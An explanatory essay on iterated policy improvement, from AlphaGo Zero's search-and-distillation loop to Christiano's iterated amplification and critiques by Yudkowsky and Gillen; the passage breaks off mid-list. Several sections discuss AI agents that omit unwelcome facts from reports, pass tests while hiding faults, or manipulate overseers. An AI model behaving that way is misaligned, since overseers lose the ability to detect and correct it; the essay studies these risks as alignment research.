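# Can repeated policy improvement with search produce powerful agents that stay aligned with human intent?

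## How AlphaGo Zero improves itself, and what was proposed on the model of it

Iterated policy improvement is a method of training artificial agents. A slow procedure, such as a search through possible futures, starts from the agent's current way of acting and works out a better one. The agent then learns to imitate the better one directly, without the slow procedure, and the two steps repeat. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, which in 2017 went from random to superhuman play without learning from any human games. In October of that year Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed using the same cycle to train agents for open-ended work, so that they become more powerful while still trying to do what people want. Researchers disagree about whether that intent would survive the repetitions, and some doubt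 that the cycle would improve agents without an outside score like the one Go provides.

Go is a game for two players, who take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. In Go, it gives every move in a board position a probability. A *value function* estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation, which in Go means how likely the player to move is to win. Each value function belongs to a particular policy, because a strong player may be likely to win from a position where a weak player would probably lose. *Self-play* is training in which the learner supplies its own opponents. AlphaGo Zero plays both colours, so its opponent is always as good as it is.

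### One turn of the loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Nature*, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's single neural network, which takes a position $s$ and returns both a list $p$ of move probabilities and a number $v$ from −1 (a sure loss) to +1 (a sure win). Training starts from random weights, so at first both outputs are noise.

To choose a move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For every move $a$ in the tree the program stores the network's initial probability $P(s,a)$ (the *prior*), the number of times $N(s,a)$ that the search has gone down that move, and the average $Q(s,a)$ of the evaluations it found below. Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps taking the move with the highest value of

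$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $c$ is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The first term is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is high for moves with a large prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits pile up. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. Its $p$ becomes the priors for the moves from there, and its $v$ travels back up the path and updates the averages. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move in training, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

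The program then converts the visit counts $N$ at the current position into new move probabilities, $\pi$, in proportion to $N^{1/\tau}$. The "temperature" $\tau$ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, which makes the probabilities proportional to the visits. After that, $\tau$ falls towards 0, and the most visited move gets all the probability.

Suppose the network gives the three moves in a position priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. At temperature 1 the new probabilities are 400/1,600 = 0.25, 1,000/1,600 = 0.625 and 200/1,600 = 0.125, so the network's second choice has become the favourite. The value function caused this change. With these counts the exploration term is about 0.050$c$ for the first move and 0.012$c$ for the second, so another simulation will go to the second move rather than the first only if the second move's average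 evaluation is higher by more than 0.038$c$. The search found positions a few moves later that $v$ rates well and that the network had initially underrated.

The program plays a move drawn from $\pi$, searches again for the other side, and carries on until the game is over and the rules determine a winner. Every position in the game now has two training targets: the search probabilities $\pi$, and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

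$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. In the example the second term stands at about 1.13 before training, and the lowest it can go is 0.90, when $p$ equals $\pi$. Gradient descent pushes the network's raw scores for the three moves in proportion to the differences $\pi - p$, that is by −0.25, +0.325 and −0.075. One step covers only part of the distance. But the same weights serve every position, so the correction also changes the network's play in similar positions that no search has ever examined. The value works the same way: if $v$ was 0.1 and the player won, the squared error is 0.81 and training pushes $v$ up.

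The updated network then guides the next round of searches. Its improved priors and value estimates direct the search to better moves and make its evaluations more accurate. The search therefore again finds stronger moves than the network would pick alone, and these become the network's next training targets.

An *improvement operator* is any procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one, usually by using more computation. Silver and colleagues call their tree search a "policy improvement operator". *Distillation* means training a fast policy to reproduce what the slow, improved one does. A *fixed point* is a policy that the operator leaves unchanged. In the example, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125 would belong to a fixed point if a search with those numbers as priors again produced visits in the ratio 400 to 1,000 to 200, and if search also reproduced its priors in every other position. The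 policy would then have nothing more to learn from the search. DeepMind's team saw smooth progress without the oscillations that earlier work had led them to expect, which is good evidence of steady improvement but doesn't prove that the loop reaches a fixed point.

### What the loop achieved

DeepMind ran the loop twice. The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. The second run used a network twice as deep and took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

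The team also rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. AlphaGo Zero's network alone, playing its most probable move without any search, reached 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015. So after 40 days of distillation, search still added more than 2,000 points. The gap between the network and its training target was smaller than this, because the tournament allowed 5 seconds of search per move, compared with 0.4 seconds in training. The loop therefore produces two agents of very different strength, the fast network and the slower search it is trained to imitate, and a claim about one does not automatically hold for the other.

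A second comparison shows that the loop can move a policy away from human behaviour. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy that is qualitatively different from human play. This is acceptable in Go because people only want the program to win.

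### The general scheme

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) published the same scheme five months before DeepMind's paper came out, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called it *expert iteration*, and they describe AlphaGo Zero as an independently developed version of it. The "expert" is a slow planner, usually a tree search, and the "apprentice" is a neural network. In each round, the apprentice plays itself to generate positions, the expert works out what to do in them, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The search guided by the new apprentice is then the expert for the next round.

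Anthony and colleagues measured the effect of a single round of the loop in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The first apprentice learned from a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. After training, it played about as well as its teacher without searching at all, winning 87 of 162 games. When the apprentice was then used to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. Consulting the network made the search about twice as slow, but the plain search with double the simulations won only 56% of games against the original, so nearly all of the gain came from the apprentice's guidance. After further rounds, their program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with hand-made Hex knowledge, in 75.3% of games at 10,000 simulations each.

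The expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much one round of such a loop can gain, and the accuracy of the imitation determines how much of that gain the next apprentice keeps. The scheme does not depend on a particular game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, used tree search to improve its policy and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes in its account of expert iteration.

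### Where a reward remains

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of 18 October 2017, that the program "becomes its own teacher". This is accurate for the policy, since the target $\pi$ comes from the program's own search, and nobody supplies human games or scores positions. But the rules of Go determine who won, regardless of how the program evaluates its own play.

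The game's score enters the loop in three places. The most important is the target $z$ for the value function: each finished game corrects $v$, and $v$ in turn steers the search from which the policy learns. The second is the search itself, where the program applies the scoring rules whenever a simulation reaches the end of the game. The third is a test for new networks. In DeepMind's set-up, a new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training games. Anthony and colleagues did without such a test in Hex, so it is probably dispensable. The value target is indispensable, because the score determines what the search and the copying make the program better at. If one reversed the scoring rule, so that the player with less of the board won, the same program with the same search would train itself to become an expert at losing ordinary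 Go.

### The proposal of October 2017

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), published a day after DeepMind's announcement, proposed the loop as a model for alignment. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully tracks what people care about. Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero as taking an operator that improves a policy and converging towards a fixed point of that operator. So if researchers could find an operator that improves a policy "while preserving its alignment", they could run the same algorithm and get agents that are both very powerful and aligned. The operators he had in mind call the current policy many times. A question-answering system could break a question into pieces, answer each separately and combine the answers, or a policy that updates a workspace of notes could run for many more steps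 and so "think longer". He called this *capability amplification*. Distillation then trains the policy to give the amplified answer directly, and the cycle repeats.

The argument works by induction. If the first policy is aligned, and neither the operator nor the copying ever turns an aligned policy into a misaligned one, then every later policy is aligned too. Christiano puts this more loosely, saying that the first policy has to be "close enough" to aligned and that thinking longer "may" make it both smarter and more aligned. He presented designing such an operator as an open but tractable research problem.

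He also ruled out the obvious candidate, tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world, writing that it would not preserve alignment. In Go, the score measures what the programmers want, so a stronger search only brings more of it. Outside games, a simple goal is nearly always a stand-in for something more complicated. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of an agent that maximises the satisfaction users report. Such an agent may end up keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating people into giving high ratings, and a better search would only find these strategies sooner.

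Christiano's description of AlphaGo Zero gets one detail wrong. He gives its operator as tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins", where a rollout is a fast play-through of the game from the position under examination. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts, but Silver and Hassabis list their absence among the features that distinguish AlphaGo Zero. Its simulations stop at a new position and use the network's $v$ for that position. The error doesn't undermine the proposal, but it obscures where the reward comes in. Most simulations stop before the game ends, so the operator relies on the network's learned estimate of who will win, and the results of finished self-play games are used to correct that estimate.

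Christiano's loop has no such results to draw on. In their 2018 paper, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the method very similar to expert iteration and say the key difference is that it has no external objective. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how a person splits up questions and combines the partial answers. In the discussion under the 2017 post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. A simulated game of Go has a winner even when both sides play at random, but a system that answers questions by consulting itself gets no comparable signal.

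### What "aligned" means in the proposal

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with H, the person it works for, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano gave the same definition in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), under the name *intent alignment*. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system can misunderstand instructions, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build a misaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

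Capability is whatever makes an agent's attempts succeed, and Elo ratings measure it in Go. A clumsy assistant may still be trying to do what its user wants, and a brilliant one may not be. An operator for Christiano's loop therefore has to preserve alignment as well as raise capability. The results in Go and Hex show that search followed by copying can raise capability a very long way, but they don't test whether it preserves alignment.

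Christiano concedes that parts of the definition are unclear, including what "trying" means for a neural network. He thinks it is a mistake to equate the network's motive with the objective that training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and they mostly pursue other things. He thinks what H "wants" is even more problematic.

He adds that for very weak systems it becomes hard to speak of alignment at all. A network with random weights is not trying to do anything. AlphaGo Zero could start from one because the results of its games guided its training. A loop without an outside score needs another source of guidance, which in the algorithm of Christiano and colleagues is the person. The network there also starts out random, so its answers are useless at first and the combined system amounts to a human expert working alone.

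## The case that the loop can keep an agent's intent

Christiano's case starts from a shortage of training signals. Training a network on a task requires a signal that distinguishes good performance from bad, and Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by who or what can provide it. A program can check the result of a game. A person can label an image or judge how well a car is driving. But no single person can understand enough of a city's transit system to judge a design for a new one, and waiting to see how the design works out would delay each new piece of data by ten years.

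People can still divide such a question into parts and combine the answers. To compare two transit designs, they might ask which is more useful, what each would cost, and what could go wrong. The person who combines the answers then has to decide how much a faster journey for many commuters is worth if it leaves a smaller group with worse service. A network that learns to reproduce the final answers learns this value judgement along with the facts, so nobody has to write down a formula for a good transit system.

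Christiano's other premise is that training an assistant to imitate a person, or to take individual steps that a person finds reasonable, is much safer than rewarding it for eventual results, because it keeps the assistant close to ordinary human behaviour. Such training also keeps the assistant close to ordinary human ability, so he proposes to gain the extra ability by having many copies work together and giving them more time. Each copy still does the kind of thing a sensible person would do, and this improvement step doesn't involve searching for whatever scores highest.

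### The algorithm of 2018

Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Iterated Amplification. In it, a person $H$ works with several copies of a network $X$, a combination written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. To answer a question $Q$, the person asks $X$ a fixed number of subquestions, getting each answer before asking the next, and then gives a final answer $A$. The network then learns to predict $A$ directly from $Q$.

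A person is too slow to produce all the examples that $X$ needs. A second network, $H'$, therefore learns to imitate the person's part in the work, which consists of choosing subquestions and combining the answers. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The person answers a sample of questions with the help of $X$, and the system records each subquestion and final answer.
2. $H'$ trains on these records.
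3. $H'$ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the help of $X$.
4. $X$ trains on the questions and answers that $H'$ and $X$ produced together.

The person has to keep contributing throughout training, because $X$ changes and $H'$ must learn how the person would respond to the new kinds of answer.

### One question through two rounds

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper involves permutations. A permutation $\sigma$ of a set of numbers sends each number to a number in the set, and no two numbers to the same number. Applying $\sigma$ to $x$ five times gives $\sigma^5(x)$. For example, if $\sigma$ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, and 8 to 3, then $\sigma^5(1) = 3$.

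$X$ sees the whole permutation. $H$ doesn't, but can look up where $\sigma$ sends any single number, and the lookup is always correct. For anything longer, $H$ divides the question by halving the power:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

For the fifth power this gives $\sigma^5(x) = \sigma(\sigma^2(\sigma^2(x)))$.

In the first round, $X$ answers at random. To find $\sigma^5(1)$, $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(1)$ and might get 6. It then asks for $\sigma^2(6)$, gets another random number, and looks up where $\sigma$ sends it. The result is no better than a guess, but $X$ trains on it anyway, since nothing in the procedure identifies it as wrong. $H$ answers questions about $\sigma^2$ correctly from the beginning because they need only two lookups. For $\sigma^2(1)$, it looks up that $\sigma$ sends 1 to 4 and 4 to 7. $X$ soon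 learns to give these answers itself.

In the second round, $H$ asks for $\sigma^2(1)$ again and this time gets 7. It asks for $\sigma^2(7)$, gets 8, and looks up $\sigma(8) = 3$, which is the right answer. $X$ now learns to give 3 directly when asked for $\sigma^5(1)$. The worthless examples from the first round are gone by then, because the system discards each example after using it about ten times.

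The first round covers the powers 2 and 3, the second covers 4 to 7, and five rounds are enough for every power up to 63. Finding $\sigma^{63}(x)$ with this rule takes 63 lookups without help from $X$, but only two questions and one lookup with a trained $X$. In the actual training, the four processes overlap, so there are no separate rounds. Christiano and colleagues' accuracy curves still show the same progression, with the amplified system becoming accurate on each range of powers slightly before $X$ does.

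Training only determines what the finished network answers, so the network may reach the answer by a completely different method, without halving anything. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. It also means that approving of every step in the division does not amount to approving of what the network does internally.

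### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks of this sort. They replaced the person with a short hand-written program and counted how many times they had to query it during training.

| Task | Typical question | How $H$ divides it | Queries to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is $\sigma^k(x)$? | Halve the power | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is $x$, if $x$ is defined as $f(y,z)$? | Evaluate $y$ and $z$, then look up $f$ | 6,000 |
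| Wildcard search | What do the values of $f$ add up to over all strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0 and then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points around $x$? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? | Find the first step, and ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |

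The problems started at size 8 and grew to 64 as $X$ improved. For comparison, the researchers trained networks on the correct answers, which is ordinary supervised learning. Iterated Amplification reached similar accuracy with "at worst a modest slowdown". Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of decompositions in the table. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both $X$ and $H'$. The method met its aim, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as matching supervised learning with less information.

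The shortest-path task most resembles tree search in Go. To find the first step of a route, $H$ asks $X$ for a suggestion, then gets an alternative, either from $X$ again or by picking a random neighbouring point. $H$ checks that both are one step away, asks $X$ how far each is from the destination, and keeps the closer one. $X$ therefore learns to make better suggestions without ever seeing a correct route.

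These results are good evidence that such a loop can be stable without a reward. But the tasks made this much easier, because all the lookups and the rules for dividing the questions were correct. In the permutation task, the lookups and rules determine every answer, so if $X$ agreed with its own amplified version on every question, it would have to be right about the second power, then the fourth, and so on. Questions about transit systems don't come with perfect lookups or a perfect rule for dividing them.

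Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy ways they would do it. The researchers chose problems that a program can solve so that they could check the answers. They also trained $X$ by plain imitation, although they expected many important applications to train $X$ to maximise rewards from the amplified system. Their training questions already covered all the subquestions that $H$ would ask, which the designer of a real system would have to arrange. OpenAI described the idea as "in its very early stages" and had not yet tried it with a human in the role of $H$.

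The experiments support the claim that the loop can make a network more capable, but they didn't test alignment. The network answered questions about permutations, each with one right answer, and had no user whose wishes it could serve or ignore. The claim about intent therefore rests on the theoretical argument.

### A person consulting copies of themselves

That argument is easiest to follow if the copying is perfect. Let $H_0$ be the person answering questions alone, and let $H_{n+1}$ be the same person answering with access to $H_n$. The first round of copying gives a network that answers exactly as the person would alone, and the second gives one that answers as the person would after consulting the first network. If each person above $H_0$ asks two subquestions, $H_1$ does the work of three people, $H_9$ does the work of 1,023, and $H_{29}$ does the work of more than a billion.

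Christiano calls the limit of this sequence HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It is a fixed point of amplification, since a person who consults HCH is also HCH. In 2016 he regarded it as the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgement, though he admitted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, because it would take infinitely many rounds and a network that could hold the result. It is useful as a standard because it splits the safety of the whole method into two questions, whether HCH would be safe and whether a trained network would approximate it in a way that is also safe.

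The hope for HCH is that it contains only well-meaning people, who divide questions in ways that people understand. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that this would make the whole system well-meaning. He argues that interactions between the members must produce most of the intelligence, and could produce other things besides intelligence.

Christiano was also unsure how capable such a system would be. A version built by prediction can't be more capable than the underlying predictor, and he guessed that it would be less capable than the predictor is in other uses. He thought a version trained to maximise the person's evaluation could probably match the underlying learning method. He also saw a conflict between power and safety, because being more guarded about what they accept from their copies makes the system more likely to reflect the person's interests but limits what it can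 do.

### The induction argument

Suppose someone wants a superhuman personal assistant. They first train a network, $A_0$, to imitate a good human assistant. It has no new abilities, but it is fast and can run in many copies. The person asks one copy to find a time for a regular team meeting, another to order lunch, and a third to balance the budget, and then combines the results. The next network, $A_1$, learns to produce the combined results directly. The person then repeats the process with copies of $A_1$, and so on.

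Christiano's induction requires that $A_0$ is aligned and that both amplification and copying keep its successors aligned. But the copying only has to work for a network weaker than its overseer.

Keeping the overseer more capable than the agent is meant to solve a problem with ordinary human feedback, where the human's ability to judge stays the same while the network improves. At some point the network can do things the human can't evaluate. In Christiano's loop, the overseer improves too. The person and many copies of $A_0$ together oversee $A_1$. Since $A_1$ is a compressed imitation of that team, it should normally be a little less capable than the team. The same is true of $A_2$ and its overseers.

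But $A_1$ is more capable than any single copy of $A_0$. The argument therefore assumes that a person and many weaker assistants can together understand what a stronger assistant is doing. A team that reasons its way to an answer will usually know why the answer is good, but it may find it much harder to work out why a network gives the same answer.

### Copying with losses

Strictly, the induction requires every copy to be perfect, and no trained copy is. AlphaGo Zero shows how a loop can work with imperfect copies. In Go, an aligned program is one that is trying to win. Tree search with a value function that rates positions more or less arbitrarily would produce a strong but misaligned program, very good at steering the game towards positions it rates highly, whether or not they lead to a win.

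AlphaGo Zero constantly has a mild form of this problem. When its value function mistakenly rates a bad position highly, the search steers toward that position. But the search also examines the positions that follow, and training lowers the rating as these turn out worse than expected. Search therefore improves the program's aim as well as its strength. Copying the search into the network makes both slightly worse, but the program still improves because it gains more from each search than it loses in the copying.

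The amplification loop could work in the same way. Distillation can lose some alignment as long as the next amplification corrects any problems this causes. Suppose $A_1$ develops a habit of scheduling meetings too early. The person notices and changes the times, so $A_2$ learns from the corrected schedule. If $A_1$ instead develops a habit of leaving unwelcome facts out of its reports, the person may not notice, because they rely on those reports. In that case, $A_2$ learns the habit too. In Go, the results of finished games eventually expose a wrong evaluation, but in the amplification loop, the person and the other copies can correct only what they can detect.

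### The basin of attraction

Christiano had already argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that the right kind of agent would help people correct it. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an agent that helps people find and fix mistakes in it, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control.

Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will tend to pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, even if it doesn't know exactly what those are. For example, an assistant with only a rough idea of what its user wants can still tell that the user would like that idea to become more accurate. Corrigible agents with many different initial errors would therefore all move towards what the overseer wants, and Christiano calls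 this range of starting points "a broad basin of attraction". He compares the sequence of agents to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam, because a small step to one side does little harm.

This makes the induction less demanding. The values of the team of person and copies may drift as the team grows, but the team will keep trying to notice the drift and deal with it unless it is large enough to destroy the team's corrigibility. Only corrigibility would then have to last through every round, and the agent's picture of what people want could start out quite inaccurate.

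Christiano also thinks that corrigibility is fairly easy to learn. An agent that considers a plan *because* it would mislead the user should have little trouble predicting that the user would object. Predicting the objection is much easier than inventing the deception, and a more intelligent agent should be better at it. The argument applies to what he calls act-based agents, which follow the overseer's current preferences about what to do, including the preference that they stay correctable. It doesn't apply to an agent that accepts correction only because it believes it shares the overseer's long-term goals, since that agent would become an adversary as soon as the goals differed slightly.

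Christiano calls his account "still not quite right and not at all formal". It leaves aside the possibility that the agent's learned predictions fail in unfamiliar situations, and he concedes that learned corrigibility wouldn't protect against this. He also concedes that some small changes to an agent would take it out of the basin, so designers would have to make such changes unlikely. A formal account is still lacking. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that the existing literature doesn't specify any goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one without losing performance, using the agent's predictions of its reward. This could help with loops that have a reward, but Christiano wanted to do without one.

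The main objection to the basin argument is that wanting to be corrected doesn't help with faults that nobody can see. Jeremy Gillen makes this objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), using the example of a company that has to build a new kind of cargo ship and can only test it on a lake. The builders quickly find and fix leaks and poor handling, but the tests don't show them how the ship will fare in a mid-ocean storm after ten years of rust. To prepare for that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. An AI system faces its equivalent of the storm after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about its own motives.

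Gillen expects some faults to appear only at that point. For example, a person may have habits that please their teachers, then drop those habits after asking whether they agree with them. Anyone who checked earlier would have found only good behaviour. A corrigible AI would be willing to report such a fault, but before the change it can only speculate about it, as its developers can. After the change, it may no longer want to report it. Training against the faults that do appear may only teach the system to stop showing them. Gillen concludes that this way of developing AI is "near guaranteed to fail".

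In the comments on the post, one reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI begins to notice a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen agreed that this can happen when a change is gradual, but said that most of the cases he had in mind were more abrupt. Another reader pointed out that people who lose their religion often have doubts long before they leave it. Gillen accepted the comparison, in which the developers are like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time, and agreed that this sometimes works.

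Gillen is right that the basin argument gives no reason to think that all important faults will be detectable. His estimate of near-certain failure has much less support. It comes from his own attempts to list ways a design could pass every test and fail later, an exercise he acknowledges may exaggerate the risk. An amplification loop also changes its agent one round at a time, which gives people more opportunities to notice a problem than a single move into untested conditions would. Gillen doubts that going slowly would help, because an agent that can do research could recognise a test and pass it. That would be a serious problem if the agent already wanted to hide something. The basin argument is about agents that don't, so a lot depends on whether the early rounds produce such agents.

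### The missing parts

Christiano has always presented the method as incomplete. One missing part is *informed oversight*: the overseer must have the information the network has about the actions it proposes. This matters most when the overseer gives rewards. An overseer who makes a decision personally will normally understand why it is a good one, but a network that searches for actions with high rewards may find one whose consequences it can predict and the overseer can't. If the overseer approves such actions, some harmful ones will get through, but rejecting them all rules out useful ones and makes the agent less capable than those of less careful developers.

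The agent must also behave well in the worst case. Training reduces the average error, which can be very low even if the agent does something disastrous in one situation in a million. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* said the hardest challenge for the approach is making the distillation step safe. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano's most plausible candidate for a solution is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make the agent misbehave and training it on them.

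Amplification makes this problem more pressing because it calls the network many times for each answer. One remedy, *reliability amplification*, is to give the same subquestion to several copies and take the majority answer. If each copy fails once in a hundred times and the failures are independent, a majority of three fails only about three times in ten thousand. But copies of the same network are likely to fail on the same inputs. *Security amplification* is meant to address such inputs by limiting how much each copy reads. For example, the top copy answering why the Roman Empire was so successful gets only the question and a few short answers from lower copies, not the web pages behind those answers. Harmful text would have to cause a failure through small fragments. Security amplification can remove weaknesses that the network learned from the human, but not those that the training process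 introduces.

The method also depends on a learned stand-in for the person, such as $H'$ in the 2018 experiments. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) discusses what this involves. The post rejects Christiano's method, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), but keeps the idea of an agent that acts only in ways its supervisor would approve of. It finds some support for that idea in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend usually won't lie to gain the friend's respect, because they can imagine what the friend would think of the plan.

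An AI might have to evaluate billions of plans, far too many for a human supervisor, so it would need a learned imitation of the supervisor's judgement. It is unclear what would happen where the imitation and the real person disagree. The imitation would also lack any knowledge the person lacks, so it couldn't assess a plan based on a branch of physics the person had never heard of. In Christiano's scheme, other copies of the imitation would explain the physics in smaller pieces. The post expresses scepticism that this would work.

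Even if all these parts can be made safe, the safe versions might take too long to develop or produce less capable agents. In 2017, Christiano put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train benign agents as capable as the best from standard reinforcement learning at "perhaps as high as 50%". A commenter on his AlphaGo Zero post was far more pessimistic. The commenter imagined OpenAI trying to build a general AI as fast as it could, and gave a 5% chance that making every distillation step safe would take at most twice as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. These numbers are all guesses, but the commenter argued that a developer could always run the same loop with the most powerful distillation method available instead of the most powerful safe one, and would probably end up with a more capable agent.

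## The case that intent is lost along the way

Yudkowsky's doubt about HCH is part of a longer critique of Christiano's method that he wrote in March 2018. Christiano added replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky's general complaint was that each answer he had heard from Christiano dealt with one problem in a way that seemed to make another worse. He couldn't find a version of the method in which everything worked at once, though he warned that he might have misunderstood it.

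### What keeps AlphaGo trying to win

Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo remains optimized for winning through every round of searching and copying because the search ultimately relies on an exact criterion for winning. Christiano's loop has no such criterion.

To show what can go wrong without an outside check, Yudkowsky imagines a network that plays Go by repeatedly updating its internal state, and that finds somewhat better moves when it runs longer. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 updates, then runs the first network from that state for another 200 updates and trains the second on the result. Repeating this won't improve play indefinitely, because the first network's moves eventually stop getting better. Further updates only make it settle on an answer, and nothing outside the network checks whether that answer is right. The resulting network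 may therefore no longer be trying to win, even though the original was.

Suppose the network overrates a certain corner formation. Lost games would correct this fault in AlphaGo Zero, but the iterated network would pass it on to every successor.

Yudkowsky concludes that amplification can only bring out what the starting agent would reach alone with unlimited time. Christiano agrees that the method does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he doesn't see this as a strong objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time. Yudkowsky would have some confidence in a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as he understood the plan, each simulated person would work for a single day, since nobody could collect enough examples of month-long work, and the first agents might be less intelligent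 than an average human. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

The Go example is mainly about ability, since a network that has stopped improving may still be choosing moves in order to win. Failure to improve becomes a problem for intent if it affects the agent's model of what people want. Christiano's answer then depends on people also converging on good judgements about what they want.

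### Well-meaning parts, and a whole that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's next objection starts from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Searle used the example to argue that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But if the room orders a meal, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order, and his good intentions wouldn't affect what the room does either.

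The same could happen in a large team. Yudkowsky imagines intelligent workers who have learned little mathematics beyond arithmetic. Each works for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra, and then stops. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses curvature, meaning how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. The method avoids writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives that measure this curvature, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knows of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design.

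The workers could still succeed by carrying out, step by step, an AI program that none of them understands. The reasoning would then come from the program. Workers allowed to refuse a step couldn't use that permission well, because nobody on the team could tell whether the step served a good purpose.

Christiano replied that he didn't claim a system is aligned because its parts are. He thought misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to build weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thought amplification could handle tasks that seemed to him even harder than the one in the example, and he wanted to test this. The test would have to use simpler tasks, since inventing algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018.

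This reply makes the narrower assumption Yudkowsky had asked for, but it does not explain how the team becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky expects that the team will eventually run something like artificial evolution to look for whatever its members approve of most. If that process were much smarter than the members, it would find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agrees that aligned people can start a misaligned search, and that the method fails if they do. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts without such a search.

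### X and only X

Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running the program on many cubes shows whether it works and how many moves it needs, but not whether it also makes the computer's memory chips emit mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem: it is much easier to check that an output does X than that it does only X.

A careless developer can use the test for X as a training signal and start immediately. No similar test exists for "only X", so a careful developer has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thinks such difficulties could together add two years to a project.

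An exact imitation of a person would avoid the problem, since its outputs would have the properties of that person's work and no others. This was what interested Yudkowsky most in Christiano's approach. But if the imitation is inexact, the protection depends on *how* it is inexact:

- If the imitation's outputs are merely close to the person's by some numerical measure, an intelligent adversary could hide harmful content in the small differences.
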